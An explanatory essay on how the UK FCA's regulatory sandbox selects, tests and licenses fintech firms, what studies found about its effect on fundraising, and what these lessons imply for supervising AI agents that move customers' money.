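# What Fintech Regulatory Sandboxes Teach About Supervising Deployed AI Agents

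## What is a regulatory sandbox, and what would supervising an AI agent require?

A regulatory sandbox is a scheme in which a regulator lets selected firms test a new product on real customers, within agreed limits, under supervision and often with some rules relaxed. The idea comes from finance, where a firm normally needs a licence before it serves its first customer, so it has to pay for the licence before it knows whether the product works or anyone wants it. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which licenses and supervises financial firms, proposed a sandbox to address this problem in 2015 and opened it in June 2016. Other countries copied the scheme for financial technology, or fintech, and governments have since extended it to artificial intelligence. They now use or propose it for AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks by taking actions, such as making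 payments, with limited human direction.

The proposal began with the Government Office for Science, whose recommendations led the Treasury to ask the FCA whether a sandbox was feasible. The FCA's reply, *Regulatory sandbox* (2015), described a "safe space" for testing products "without immediately incurring all the normal regulatory consequences". From the start, the scheme's stated aims were to bring products to market faster and more cheaply, to have more of them tested, to build in consumer protection early, and to help innovators raise finance. The FCA reasoned that investors put a lower value on a young firm when they cannot judge its regulatory risk. To gauge the size of this effect, it had to use an estimate from the pharmaceutical industry, where regulatory uncertainty might cut valuations by about 15%.

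Regulatory sandboxes spread quickly. The World Bank's *Global Experiences from Regulatory Sandboxes* (2020) drew on 73 fintech sandboxes in 57 countries, 70% of them in emerging and developing economies. The most recent count, from the Datasphere Initiative's *AI sandboxes and the private sector* (2026), is 263 sandboxes of all kinds in 93 countries, including 90 AI sandboxes in 39 countries.

### From application to exit

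A firm can apply online at any time of year, though in the early years the FCA accepted firms in two batches annually. The FCA's *Regulatory Sandbox eligibility criteria* lists five criteria that a firm must meet. The product must be in scope, which means it is for the UK market and the FCA regulates either the activity or the firms that would use it. It must be a genuine innovation, with few or no comparable products on sale. It must have the potential to benefit consumers, such as through lower prices or better security, and the firm must have considered the risks to them. The firm must be ready to test, with a developed plan, the money to carry it out and a way to compensate customers. The firm must also need the sandbox's support, so one that already has its own supervisor at the FCA or a large compliance department has a weaker case than a start-up whose product fits the existing rules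 badly.

According to the FCA's *Apply to the Regulatory Sandbox*, staff first spend two to three weeks deciding whether an application can go forward. Rejected applicants get no detailed feedback and cannot appeal. A panel of senior decision makers then takes eight to twelve weeks to review the rest, and most applicants do not get through. Each successful firm gets a case officer, who works with it for about four weeks on the test and the legal permission it needs. An earlier version of *Apply to the Regulatory Sandbox* allowed six to twelve months for one such permission, a restricted licence, which is at least as long as the test itself.

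The procedure centres on the test plan. In its application guide, the FCA asks the firm what hypothesis it wants to check, what result it expects, and what it will compare the result with. The firm proposes numerical measures of success and non-numerical ones, such as customer surveys. It also states what kind of customers it will recruit and how many. The number should be large enough to be informative but small enough to expose few people. These numbers can become legally binding, because the FCA restricts a new firm's licence so that the firm can test only up to the volumes in its plan (*Regulatory sandbox lessons learned report*, 2017).

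Safeguards vary from test to test. In 2015 the FCA considered following the model of clinical trials, with customers giving informed consent to the risks and the compensation offered. It worried that less sophisticated customers might not understand which rights they were giving up, and that cautious people would stay away, leaving results that reflected only those willing to take risks. It also considered making firms cover all losses, including investment losses, and show that they had the capital to do so. The FCA preferred to decide protections case by case. For automated financial advice, for example, it has had qualified advisers check the algorithm's output. In one test the FCA described, customers received their report immediately but were told not to act on it until a second message confirmed that the advice was suitable.

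Every firm also needs an exit plan that explains how it would close the test early, what would happen to customers who already had the product, and how it would handle their claims. FCA tests normally last about six months. Across the sandboxes the World Bank examined, tests lasted from two weeks to two years.

In the exit stage, the firm has three months after testing ends to write and submit a final report on the results, which the FCA reviews. If the firm holds a restricted licence, it applies to have the restrictions lifted, a step known as a variation of permission. In the FCA's original flow chart, the firm decides whether to offer the product more widely after the regulator has read the report, and the chart includes no pass mark for the product.

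### What the four legal tools change

The FCA says in *Regulatory Sandbox* that its scheme is "not regulatory exempt". A firm that does regulated business during a test needs permission like any other. It can obtain one or more of four legal tools, which leave the customer in different positions.

Restricted authorisation is a licence to do regulated business only up to the volumes set for the test. It removes the most basic obstacle to testing, which is that providing financial services without authorisation is a criminal offence (Ferguson, 2016). The firm must meet requirements proportionate to its small scale. Customers can still take complaints to the Financial Ombudsman Service, and claim from the Financial Services Compensation Scheme if the firm fails, where the activity falls within those bodies' remits. The FCA used this tool more than any other in the sandbox's first year.

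A waiver goes further by exempting a named firm from a named rule, usually on conditions, so that the firm may do what would otherwise be a breach. The law allows this only if the rule would be unduly burdensome or would not achieve its purpose, and only if waiving it does not harm the FCA's objectives. The regulator cannot waive national or international law. A waiver can leave customers with less protection. The FCA warned in 2015 that the compensation scheme would cover a customer affected by a waiver only where the firm had also broken the general law, for instance through negligence. A waiver might also affect the ombudsman's decision and make it harder to sue for breach of statutory duty.

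With individual guidance, the FCA explains how it interprets its rules for one firm's test. A firm that follows the guidance knows that the FCA will not act against it. The guidance does not change the rules or access to the ombudsman and the compensation scheme, though the FCA thought that guidance, too, might hamper some civil claims.

A no-action letter is a regulator's written statement that it does not intend to take enforcement action over specified conduct. The FCA issues one only when neither guidance nor a waiver is suitable. The letter covers only the FCA's disciplinary action, lasts only as long as the test, and does not change the firm's liability to its customers.

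Under the 2015 design, payment institutions could not use restricted authorisation or waivers. They were covered by their own regulations, which included a lighter form of registration for small firms. The FCA's current pages mention restricted registration as well as restricted authorisation. The permission a firm needs still depends on what its product does with the money, and this is difficult to settle when the product is an AI system that makes payments.

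### Two neighbours of the sandbox

People often confuse the sandbox with the innovation hub, a regulator's advice service for new firms. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance (CCAF) calls the hub an innovation office and describes it as a dedicated help desk that clarifies regulation. The FCA's version, Innovation Pathways, serves firms that are not ready to test. A hub can tell the maker of a payment app which rules apply, but it does not waive any of them or monitor the app while customers use it.

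The other related concept is also called a sandbox. Software developers have long used the word for a sealed-off technical environment, and several regulators now provide one. The FCA's Digital Sandbox gives firms data sets for building and testing prototypes, and its Supercharged Sandbox (2025) offers AI developers advanced technical resources and regulatory expertise. Such environments often use synthetic data (artificial records made to resemble real ones), which keeps actual customers' details out of the test. In 2015, the FCA had already proposed that industry build a "virtual sandbox" of this kind. No customer could come to harm in it, but one drawback was that firms could not use it to observe customers behaving normally, unaware that they were in a test.

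The difference matters for the figure of 90 AI sandboxes. The Datasphere Initiative's *Bridging governance and growth* (2026) counts only 46 of them as regulatory, with another 15 operational and 13 hybrids of the two. In the classification used in the OECD's *Why AI Sandboxes matter for responsible innovation and public trust*, an operational sandbox is testing infrastructure with controlled access to data. The number of sandboxes in which a regulator oversees a product used by real customers must therefore be well below 90.

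### An agent that pays the bills

Suppose a firm sells an AI agent that moves a customer's money between accounts and pays the household bills. The customer connects a current account and a savings account and gives the agent one instruction, to pay what is due and keep spare money in savings. Each day the agent reads the balances and any new bills, works out what will fall due before the next salary arrives, transfers money if the current account is about to run short, and sends the payments. Nobody approves the individual steps. A chatbot that explains an electricity bill is not an agent in this sense, and neither is a standing order, which repeats a payment the customer fixed in advance.

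Products like this are close to the market. In 2026, 37% of applications to the FCA's innovation services involved AI, up from 31% the year before, according to the FCA's *What we're learning from firms engaging with our innovation services* (2026). *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (Albu, 2026) reports that the regulator worries most about agents that go beyond giving information and start to move money, arrange borrowing or invest at speed and scale. Some of these products will need authorisation at launch, and others may need it later. For instance, a chatbot that explains an electricity bill may need permission once an update lets it pay the bill.

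To supervise the bill-paying agent, a regulator would first want to know how often it errs. The answer depends on whether one counts errors per household or across all households. If the agent gets one payment in a thousand wrong, a household with ten bills a month will see an error about once in eight years and will probably think the product is excellent. Across a million such households, the agent makes 10,000 errors a month.

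Errors also differ in severity. Paying the gas bill two days late costs little, but paying a forged invoice from a savings account could cost a customer everything in it. An average would hide the severe errors among the minor ones. Because every customer has the same agent, a single fault, such as misreading a supplier's new invoice format, can also affect thousands of accounts in one morning, whereas human bookkeepers make their mistakes one at a time.

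The loss could fall on the customer, the firm that sold the agent, the bank that carried out the payment or the company that built the underlying AI model. In a sandbox test the customer can still bring a claim against the firm, though a waiver or individual guidance may make some claims harder to win. None of the four legal tools divides the loss among the other businesses in the chain. The FCA appears to have recognised this problem. Its *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) is addressed to technology providers and social media platforms as well as financial firms. Its planned framework will cover agent identity, delegated authority, accountability and execution, according to PYMNTS's *UK’s FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance* (2026). For the bill-paying agent, delegated authority would mean a record of what the customer allowed it to do. Without that record, it is hard to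 tell whether a payment was an error.

The customer, the firm and the regulator may each need a way to stop the agent, but none of them can count on recovering money that has already left the account. Stopping the agent also carries risks. If the firm switches it off the night before the rent is due, the rent goes unpaid. The exit plan the FCA already requires suits this problem well, provided the firm states in it who will take over the payments.

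Finally, a supervisor would need to know whether the version on sale is the one it saw in the test. The firm may rewrite the agent's instructions or connect it to new services, and its supplier may replace the underlying AI model. The FCA's application guide has questions relevant to errors, losses and stopping, but none about whether the product will stay the same after the test. In fintech there was little reason to ask. The FCA considers it a benefit of testing that firms keep revising their products in response to what they find.

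### Four things a sandbox may deliver

A sandbox can produce four things, and success at one is easily mistaken for success at another. Legal clarity means that the firm learns, mostly through guidance, which rules apply to its agent. Market access, which restricted authorisation provides, is the chance to serve paying customers sooner or more cheaply than the ordinary route allows. Regulatory learning means that the regulator sees a new technology closely and may write better rules as a result. The bill-paying customer would care most about assurance, which is evidence, checked by someone other than the seller, that the agent will behave acceptably in the use for which the firm deploys it.

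The FCA openly pursues the first three through its procedure but is wary of the fourth. In its guide, it tells applicants that it will not endorse their proposals, and seeking "endorsement, kite-marking, or any kind of broad regulatory sign-off" counts against an application. The FCA also keeps each proposal confidential unless the firm consents to disclosure or the law requires it, so outsiders cannot easily examine the evidence. Even so, the Datasphere Initiative observes that acceptance into a sandbox can serve as external validation for a start-up with little capital and make it more appealing to investors. Yet the regulator accepts a firm before the test begins, when it has seen only an application form and a test plan.

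## Which firms get in, and what does selection do to the evidence?

The FCA released the sandbox's admission figures in May 2026, in a freedom-of-information reply headed *Information on number of sandbox applications received from 2021-2025* (2026). It accepted 24 of the 69 firms that applied to the first cohort. By the end of 2023 it had received 629 applications and accepted 172, or 27%. In the financial year 2025/26 it received 142 applications and accepted 14.

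| Period | Applications | Acceptances | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohort 1 (2016) | 69 | 24 | 35% |
| Cohort 2 (2017) | 77 | 31 | 40% |
| Cohort 3 (2017) | 61 | 18 | 30% |
| Cohort 4 (2018) | 69 | 29 | 42% |
| Cohort 5 (2019) | 99 | 29 | 29% |
| Cohort 6 (2020) | 68 | 22 | 32% |
| Cohort 7 (2021) | 58 | 13 | 22% |
| After cohort 7, to December 2022 | 77 | 2 | 3% |
| January to December 2023 | 51 | 4 | 8% |
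| April 2023 to March 2024 (overlaps with the row above) | 43 | 4 | 9% |
| April 2024 to March 2025 | 52 | 16 | 31% |
| April 2025 to March 2026 | 142 | 14 | 10% |

The later rows are less reliable. The FCA calculated some figures by subtracting from published totals, some applications were still awaiting a decision, and its public list includes a firm only once testing begins. Two acceptances out of 77 may therefore be an undercount.

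The fall in the last row is simpler to explain, because applications rose by 173% in a year while the number of firms the FCA took on hardly changed. According to *Theme 4*, a page of the FCA's performance statistics, the FCA gives priority to firms that can test with real customers and apply for authorisation within three months. If applicants were equally good in both years, a firm applying in 2025/26 had about a third of the chance it would have had a year earlier.

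The most common reasons for refusal in 2025/26 were that the firm did not need the sandbox's support (59%) and that its product was not genuinely innovative (58%), with some firms failing on both counts. The FCA's *Innovation Insights* lists the kinds of business it often turns away, including payment services that are no longer new, budgeting tools that resemble mature products, and "buy now, pay later" lending that has become conventional. It suggests the ordinary authorisation route for some of them. Refusal often means that a product is familiar, so it would be a mistake to assume that the FCA found the refused firms unsafe.

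The 2026 reply gives 55 acceptances for the first two cohorts, but the FCA's 2017 report on the sandbox's first year gives 50. The FCA does not explain the difference, though its announcements at the time suggest that the higher figure counts some firms twice. Six of the 24 firms accepted into cohort 1 were not ready and were due to join cohort 2, according to the FCA's *Financial Conduct Authority unveils successful sandbox firms* (2016). The FCA's *Financial Conduct Authority provides update on regulatory sandbox* then named 24 firms that were ready to test in cohort 2. One of them, the bond-issuing platform Nivaura, had already appeared among the 18 named for cohort 1. Counting Nivaura once, the two lists name 41 firms, the same number that had tested or were testing according to the 2017 report.

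### Firms that were accepted but never tested

Of the 50 firms in the 2017 report, nine never ran a test. Some could not secure the business partners they needed. Banks refused accounts to others, especially payment firms and those using distributed ledgers (shared databases such as blockchains), which stopped some tests from going ahead as planned. Firms that wanted to underwrite insurance often could not meet the requirements for becoming an insurer, and the FCA suggested that they sell policies backed by an established insurer. Banks and insurers therefore also help decide, for their own commercial reasons, which products get tested.

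Later dropout appears to have been heavier. The FCA's *10 Year Anniversary* reviews its innovation services up to the end of 2023. Among wholesale firms, which serve other businesses instead of the public, only 44% of those accepted into the sandbox had tested their product. The share was 36% in retail lending and 25% among firms that wanted to issue investment funds as digital tokens, but 60% among firms selling compliance software and 67% among those trying to reach people whom banks serve badly. The FCA accepted TrustElevate, which verifies that an adult is a child's parent or guardian, and received its test plan, but the firm never ran the test. It still sells age checks for children.

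Dropout can make results look better, because a success rate calculated at one stage leaves out the firms lost earlier. The FCA reported in 2017 that about 90% of the firms that completed testing in cohort 1 were continuing towards a wider launch. That is about 16 of 18 firms. They were about two thirds of the 24 firms accepted and less than a quarter of the 69 that applied, and only this last share describes what happened to a typical applicant.

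### The firms a sandbox never sees

A regulator that accepted every applicant to its sandbox would still learn only about firms that chose to apply. In *Regulatory Sandboxes* (2025), Hilary Allen, a law professor at American University, points out that firms that have designed their products to comply fully with existing law don't need a sandbox, and firms that claim the law doesn't cover them have no reason to ask for relief from it. Allen adds that regulators often choose among applicants with few established criteria, so what they learn is skewed from the start. She accepts that this knowledge may still be valuable, but doubts that a sandbox is the only or best way to get it.

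The complaint about criteria applies less to the FCA, which publishes its own. But those criteria widen the gap Allen describes, because they count against an applicant whose business model "easily fits the existing regulatory framework". The FCA has a sensible reason for this, since such a firm would take up a case officer's time without raising a difficult question. As a result, though, the regulator has no ordinary, compliant product in the sandbox to compare with the unusual ones.

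The firms that do apply are mostly very small. In 2025, 87% of applicants to the sandbox and the FCA's advice service were start-ups with fewer than ten employees, and 90% were using the FCA's innovation services for the first time. Up to the end of 2023, new entrants made up 94% of applicants to the two services in payments and 96% in retail lending. The large firms that have taken part, including HSBC and Lloyds in cohort 1 and the credit-reference company Experian in cohort 2, are exceptions. Watching a five-person firm serve a few hundred customers, with a case officer on call, teaches a regulator little about how a bank would run the same product for millions.

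When a test has to satisfy several regulators, few firms get through. According to Allen, the Global Financial Innovation Network, a group of financial regulators, invited firms in 2020 to test in several countries at once. Each firm had to meet the entry criteria of every country it chose. Of 38 applications, nine passed the assessment and two reached live testing. An AI agent sold across borders would face the same difficulty.

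### Admission as a privilege

Selection also affects the firms left outside. A sandbox has to offer something of value or nobody would apply, but whatever it offers gives the chosen firms an advantage over their rivals. Brian Knight and Trace Mitchell, in *The Sandbox Paradox* (2020), call this a form of economic privilege granted by government. In their hypothetical example, one firm gets a limited licence for its test, while a competitor has to pay for a full one. The admitted firm wins customers and builds a brand while the competitor spends its money on the licence.

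Sandbox firms also get answers from the regulator, while competitors would have to hire lawyers and settle for less certainty. Two firms that behave identically may face different legal risks because only one applied for relief. Investors may also take admission as a sign that the regulator has examined the firm and thinks well of it. Knight (2022), in *Maryland Should Consider Creating a Regulatory Sandbox*, told state legislators that access could become a "golden ticket".

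Knight and Mitchell do not conclude that governments should abandon sandboxes. They acknowledge that when they wrote there was little data to show whether the harm was occurring, and they propose ways to reduce it:

- Regulators should define innovation broadly, and should count a competitor's earlier admission in an applicant's favour, as Utah does.
- They could admit every firm that meets fixed criteria, as Australia did in its original scheme, or let trade associations apply on behalf of their members.
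- They should give refused firms written reasons or a right of appeal, and let them apply again.
- Tests should last no longer than their purpose requires.
- Regulators should publish the legal reasoning behind the guidance they give, without revealing trade secrets.
- Enforcement staff should not treat a firm's absence from the sandbox as a sign of bad faith.

The FCA does the opposite on several of these points. It counts similar products already on sale against an applicant, and it gives firms refused at the first stage neither detailed feedback nor an appeal. It comes closer on publication, since *Innovation Insights* summarises the legal questions the FCA most often answers and cites the relevant rules. Admitting more firms would be expensive because each one needs staff time. Allen cites a 2019 study in which almost two thirds of the regulators interviewed had significantly underestimated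 the resources their sandboxes would need.

If Knight and Mitchell are right, comparing sandbox firms with their competitors can also exaggerate what the sandbox achieves. Suppose admission brings a firm 1,000 extra customers, 400 of whom would otherwise have gone to a refused rival. The gap between the two firms widens by 1,400 customers, but the market gains only 600. The refused firm is a poor guide to what would have happened without the sandbox, because it lost customers to the admitted firm.

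### How selection can look like success

Selection matters most when someone claims that sandbox firms behave better than others. Taking part may have changed the firms, which is a treatment effect. Better firms may also have applied, or the regulator may have chosen better ones, which is a screening effect.

Suppose that a third of the 142 applicants in 2025/26, about 47 firms, would break the rules at some point in the next few years. If the FCA chose 14 applicants at random, it would expect to admit about five of these future offenders. If its staff were good at spotting careless firms, and the rate among those admitted were half as high, or one in six, the expected number would fall to about two. The other 45 would be among the 128 refused firms, where the rate would be 35%.

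The next assumption is that neither the case officers' advice nor the test itself changes how any firm behaves. A few years later, 17% of sandbox firms have broken the rules, compared with 35% of refused firms. The whole difference already existed when the FCA chose the firms, but it could easily be mistaken for evidence that the sandbox halved misconduct.

Selection can also hide a real benefit. Because the FCA favours firms whose products fit the rules badly, it may admit more future offenders than a random draw would. Suppose seven of the 14 would break the rules without the test, and the test stops two of them. Five of the 14 (36%) would still break the rules, compared with about 32% of the refused firms. The sandbox would appear to have made firms slightly worse, even though it prevented more than a quarter of the expected offences.

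Small numbers add to the problem. If 14 firms were drawn at random and the test had no effect, two or fewer would be offenders about one time in ten. Combining several years of admissions would reduce the role of chance, but it would not remove the effect of screening, which pushes the result in the same direction each year as long as the FCA chooses firms in the same way. To separate the effect of screening from that of the test, a researcher needs to know how the admitted firms would have behaved without the test. The best guide would be refused firms that were nearly as strong, but the FCA names only the firms that begin testing.

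### Which AI agent developers would apply?

Judging from the FCA's criteria and its past applicants, the AI agent developer most likely to apply to a sandbox is a start-up like the seller of the bill-paying agent described earlier. Its product moves money, so it may need a licence, and few similar products are on sale. The firm has no supervisor at the FCA to consult, and it has to persuade investors that regulators will let it operate. But many such firms may want advice more than a test. The FCA received roughly 370 applications involving algorithms or AI up to the end of 2023, of which 86% were for its advice service and 14% for the sandbox.

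Banks would have a weaker case for admission, since they already have supervisors and compliance departments. Some are testing AI through a separate FCA scheme, AI Live Testing, whose second group of firms includes Barclays, Lloyds Banking Group and UBS. Later competitors might also be kept out. The FCA could well reject the tenth company to offer a bill-paying agent for not being innovative enough, even if its agent is cheaper and less carefully built than the first. A developer that knows its agent makes frequent mistakes also has a reason to stay away, because it would have to propose measures of success and report the results to the regulator.

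The most important firms missing from a sandbox would probably be the companies behind general-purpose assistants. The FCA's *AI and the future of retail financial services (The Mills Review)* (2026) predicts that AI systems will initiate transactions and carry out financial decisions within limits the customer has agreed. Stanciuc's *A senior FCA official says Britain should weigh regulating AI models directly* (2026) reports that Sheldon Mills, the FCA executive director who led the review, wants the regulator to consider whether models such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini need regulating as they come to influence people's financial decisions. Deloitte's *The future of AI regulation in UK financial services* reports that the review gives the FCA three to six months to examine the use of general-purpose models that operate outside its remit.

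A sandbox has no financial rule to relax for a company that remains outside that remit. Applying might even weaken the company's position, because requesting a restricted licence would suggest that it needed one. Such companies belong to Allen's second missing group, the firms that say the law does not apply to them. If a customer asked the company's assistant to log in to a bank's website and pay the gas bill, the assistant would be doing the same job as the start-up's agent, but the FCA would have no test plan, no agreed limit on customer numbers and no final report.

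## Did sandboxes help firms raise money?

A start-up that sells a bill-paying agent needs investors long before it makes a profit. One of the FCA's aims for its sandbox was to help start-ups raise money, and two studies have tested whether it did, using UK firms that entered between 2016 and 2019. *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2024) found that firms raised 15% more capital after they entered and were 50% more likely to raise any. *The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the FinTech Industry* (Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan, 2022) found that entering the sandbox had no detectable effect on fundraising, although sandbox firms raised money more often than similar start-ups.

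### Early entrants compared with later ones

Cornelli and colleagues address selection mainly by comparing sandbox firms with each other. The firms entered in five cohorts between November 2016 and April 2019, so in early 2017 one cohort was in the sandbox and four had yet to enter. If the FCA chose every cohort the same way, the later firms show roughly what would have happened to the earlier ones without the sandbox.

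*Inside the Regulatory Sandbox* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2020), an earlier version of the paper, describes the method in detail. The data came from PitchBook, a commercial database of investment deals, and covered 2014 to mid-2019. Of the 118 firms the FCA had accepted, the researchers found 106 in PitchBook. They excluded eight that were large or belonged to large companies, such as HSBC and Lloyds, and others with missing details, which left 56. They recorded how much each firm raised in each quarter, entering zero if the data showed no deal, which produced 908 observations.

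In simplified form, their regression is:

log(1 + amount raised) = β × after entry + firm effect + quarter effect + error

The coefficient β is the change after a firm enters the sandbox. The firm effect absorbs anything permanent about a firm, such as a talented founder, so the regression compares each firm with its own past. The quarter effect absorbs anything that affected all firms at once, such as a boom in venture capital. A stricter version gives each industry its own effect in each quarter.

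With firm and quarter effects, β was 0.148, which Cornelli and colleagues read as an increase of about 15%, or $700,000, in the amount raised. The chance that a firm would raise money in a given quarter rose by 3.1 percentage points, which they describe as an increase of about 50% because the average chance was 6.1%. Firms about to enter the sandbox had not already begun to raise more than the others. The gain was strongest in the first two quarters after entry and faded after about two years.

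The researchers also compared sandbox firms with firms that never entered. From a random sample of about 1,400 other fintechs, they picked 158 that resembled 54 of the sandbox firms in age, industry, location, business status and the sex of the chief executive. In the strictest version, the sandbox firms' funding rose by 15.1% relative to the matched firms. When the researchers tried two other matching methods, the increase was only 2.7% to 6.4%.

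The design controls for permanent differences between firms, but not for when they enter the sandbox. A firm decides when to apply, and the FCA wants firms that are ready to test. A firm that has just finished its product is probably also about to seek money to launch it. Its funding would then rise around the time it entered even if the sandbox had no effect, and because there would be no earlier rise, funding trends before entry would not reveal the problem.

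Missing deals are another weakness. The researchers dropped 36 deals with no date and 83 with no recorded size. That is a lot, because the 56 firms had recorded funding in only about 55 of 908 firm-quarters (6.1%). A firm whose only deal in a quarter had no recorded size counts as having raised nothing that quarter. If firms became more willing to publish deal sizes once they were in the sandbox, their measured funding would rise even if they raised no more money.

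The 15% figure is hard to interpret, so the study is better evidence that funding rose than of how much it rose. The researchers added one to each amount before taking logarithms, because zero has no logarithm, and this makes the result depend on the unit of money. Their largest quarterly amount, $387 million, appears in the logged data as 1.583, which is the logarithm of 4.87, or 3.87 plus one, so the unit must have been $100 million. With that unit, an increase of 0.148 in the logged amount, starting from zero, is about $16 million. That is more than three times the average quarterly amount of $4.7 million, whereas a 15% increase on that average is $700,000.

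The 2024 version adds that entry improved firms' survival and led to more patenting. Survival is hard to compare because a firm has to stay in business long enough to enter the sandbox, while a firm in a comparison group can close at any time. eMarketer's *More than one-fifth of fintechs in the UK regulator's sandbox have collapsed* compares the 22% closure rate among sandbox firms with the 60% of all new UK businesses that fail within three years. This cruder comparison is worse because most new businesses have not had to show a regulator a developed plan and the money to carry it out. The closure rate also varied considerably between cohorts, with nine of the 24 firms in cohort 2 having closed but only five of the 29 in cohort 4.

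### Sandbox firms compared with similar start-ups

Hellmann and colleagues wanted to separate the advantage of being the kind of firm that gets in from the advantage of having been in. They used a regression with a term for each:

outcome = β × ever admitted + γ × after entry + controls + industry effect + quarter effect + error

"Ever admitted" equals one for a sandbox firm in every period, including those before it entered. "After entry" equals one only after it enters. For a firm that entered in June 2017, "ever admitted" is one in both 2016 and 2018, while "after entry" is zero in 2016 and one in 2018. Both are always zero for a firm that never entered. β measures how much sandbox firms already differed from other firms before entry, and γ measures any further change after entry. The researchers call β "screening" and γ "momentum". They avoid the word "treatment" because the FCA does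 not admit firms at random, but γ is their nearest equivalent to a treatment effect.

The study matched each sandbox firm with one start-up from the same narrow industry and founding year, picked at random from Beauhurst, a database of high-growth UK companies. It excluded firms that were more than seven years old when they entered the sandbox, and kept up to three years of data before entry and up to three years after. This left 46 pairs with company accounts and 38 with fundraising records.

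The sandbox firms were larger than the matched firms, with 22 employees on average against 11, and liabilities of £3.2 million against £0.9 million. Higher liabilities do not clearly indicate success, and the two groups' assets did not differ significantly. Sandbox firms raised money in 17.4% of quarters and matched firms in 12.8%. In the regression that used only whether a firm was ever admitted to the sandbox, the gap was 4.6 percentage points and statistically significant.

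In these matched comparisons, none of the after-entry coefficients for assets, liabilities, employees or fundraising was significant. The coefficient for the quarterly chance of raising money was −0.014, a fall of 1.4 percentage points, with a t-statistic of −0.39. The t-statistic is the estimate divided by its standard error, and researchers usually want a value beyond about 2 in either direction. With the after-entry term included, the ever-admitted gap grew slightly to 5.5 points but was no longer significant (t = 1.66), so the evidence for screening is also fairly weak.

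They repeated the exercise with only sandbox firms, comparing early entrants with later ones as Cornelli and colleagues had. The change in the chance of raising money was now +1.4 points, again far from significant (t = 0.38). Firms in this sample had more staff after they entered, but that result passed only the looser 10% test of significance.

### Do the studies contradict each other?

The estimate of −1.4 points is not statistically significant, but the sandbox may still have had an effect. The standard error is about 3.6 points, so the 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of true effects compatible with the data) runs from about −8 to +6 points. The 3.1-point increase that Cornelli and colleagues found is well inside that range.

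| | Cornelli and colleagues | Hellmann and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox firms in the funding analysis | 56 | 38 |
| Comparison | Later entrants; separately, 158 matched firms | One matched high-growth start-up per firm |
| Fixed effects | Firm and quarter | Industry and quarter |
| Quarters in which sandbox firms raised money | 6.1% | 17.4% |
| Change in that chance after entry | +3.1 points | −1.4 points |
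| 95% confidence interval | +0.4 to +5.8 points | −8.4 to +5.6 points |

Percentage points may be the wrong unit, though, because firms in the two samples raised money at such different rates. In Hellmann and colleagues' data, sandbox firms raised money in 19.6% of the quarters before they entered. A 50% increase on that would be 9.8 points, which is outside both their interval and the one for their sample of sandbox firms alone, which ends at about +8.6. Their results are therefore hard to reconcile with the 50% figure, but not with a smaller gain. The first study's interval is equivalent to a relative increase of 6% to 96%, so an increase of 20%, for example, would fit both studies.

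The 50% may be too high in any case. The regression with firm and quarter effects used only 616 of Cornelli and colleagues' 908 observations, probably because it has to drop firms that never raised money. Firms raised money in about 9% of the remaining quarters, so a rise of 3.1 percentage points is an increase of about a third.

Hellmann and colleagues suggest that the results differ partly because Cornelli and colleagues let the effect of entry vary with a firm's age, its location and the sex of its chief executive. The main coefficient in such a regression gives the effect for a firm with zero on all these variables, here a brand-new firm outside London without a male chief executive. Cornelli and colleagues do not mention adjusting the variables to make the coefficient apply to an average firm. If they made no such adjustment, the 15% applies to a rare kind of firm, because four fifths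 of the 56 firms had male chief executives and about half were in London.

Other differences probably matter too. Hellmann and colleagues don't use firm effects, so their estimates are more vulnerable to changes in which firms are in the sample each quarter. They also average over as many as twelve quarters after entry, which would dilute a gain that was strongest in the first two. Beauhurst lists companies partly because they have already raised equity, so the matched firms were unusually successful.

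A modest, temporary gain in funding seems more likely than none. But both studies cover too few firms to establish its size, and some of the apparent gain may have arisen because firms applied when they were about to raise money anyway.

### Legal clarity or a mark of approval?

If entry did help firms raise money, there are two main explanations. The case officer's advice and the restricted licence may have reduced the risk that the regulator would later stop the business or force it to change its product. Or investors may have read admission as the regulator's approval, a certification effect that would improve their opinion of the firm without reducing that risk.

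Both are treatment effects, because a firm gets neither until it is admitted. Hellmann and colleagues use "certification" to mean the FCA's selection of better companies, and count it as part of screening. But investors can react to an admission only after it happens. If they treat it as approval, funding should rise after entry, and Hellmann and colleagues could not detect such a rise.

Cornelli and colleagues found evidence for both explanations. The effect was about 11% for firms below the median age and 3% for older ones, as one would expect if admission reassured investors about firms they knew little about. Among new investors, the American share rose by 20 percentage points while the British share did not change. Foreign investors know less about a British start-up, so a regulator's decision should matter more to them. The main evidence for legal clarity is that firms gained about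 9% when the chief executive had a background in law or finance, compared with 19% otherwise. Those chief executives presumably needed less help from a case officer.

Each of these findings has another possible explanation. The smaller gain for firms whose founders have legal training is also consistent with certification, because investors may trust those founders without needing the FCA's opinion. The foreign investors may have found the firm on the FCA's published list. Cornelli and colleagues argue that publicity alone doesn't explain the results, because it should have helped every kind of firm, but they concede in a footnote that it could help small and young firms most.

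Timing is better evidence for certification. Funding rose almost immediately after firms entered the sandbox, whereas it would have climbed slowly if investors had been learning from firms' performance. With the first four quarters after entry excluded, the estimate fell to 4% and was no longer significant. The quick rise could also mean that investors valued the restricted licence itself, which a firm needs to start trading.

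A better test would compare sandbox firms with similar firms in Innovation Pathways, the FCA's advice service, which offers regulatory guidance but not the public status of a sandbox firm. The FCA had accepted 735 applications to the service by the end of 2023. If funding rose as much for the advice-service firms as for the sandbox firms, guidance would be the more likely cause. If it rose less, admission to the sandbox or the licence would be more likely. Neither team made this comparison.

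### Effects on other firms

According to Hellmann and colleagues, the sandbox mainly benefited the fintech industry as a whole. They counted new high-growth companies in 23 industries, and companies raising money in 18, from 2015 to 2020, excluding the sandbox firms. For each firm that entered the sandbox, about 9% more companies started up in the same industry two quarters later, and about 4% more raised money after a year. They found no such relationship in the quarters before entry, which counts against the idea that sandbox firms merely came from industries that were already booming.

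One possible mechanism is imitation. The researchers cite the first regulated equity crowdfunding platform, which agreed with the FCA that investors could certify themselves through online tutorials and quizzes. Later platforms could expect the regulator to accept the same arrangement.

The size of the effect is hard to believe. The industry categories are official codes such as "computer programming activities", which covered a fifth of the 46 sandbox firms with accounts. Most programming companies have nothing to do with finance, and it is unclear why one fintech's test should raise the number of new programming companies by 9%. The results are also patchy, with only two of the eight estimates for the four quarters after entry significant at the 5% level.

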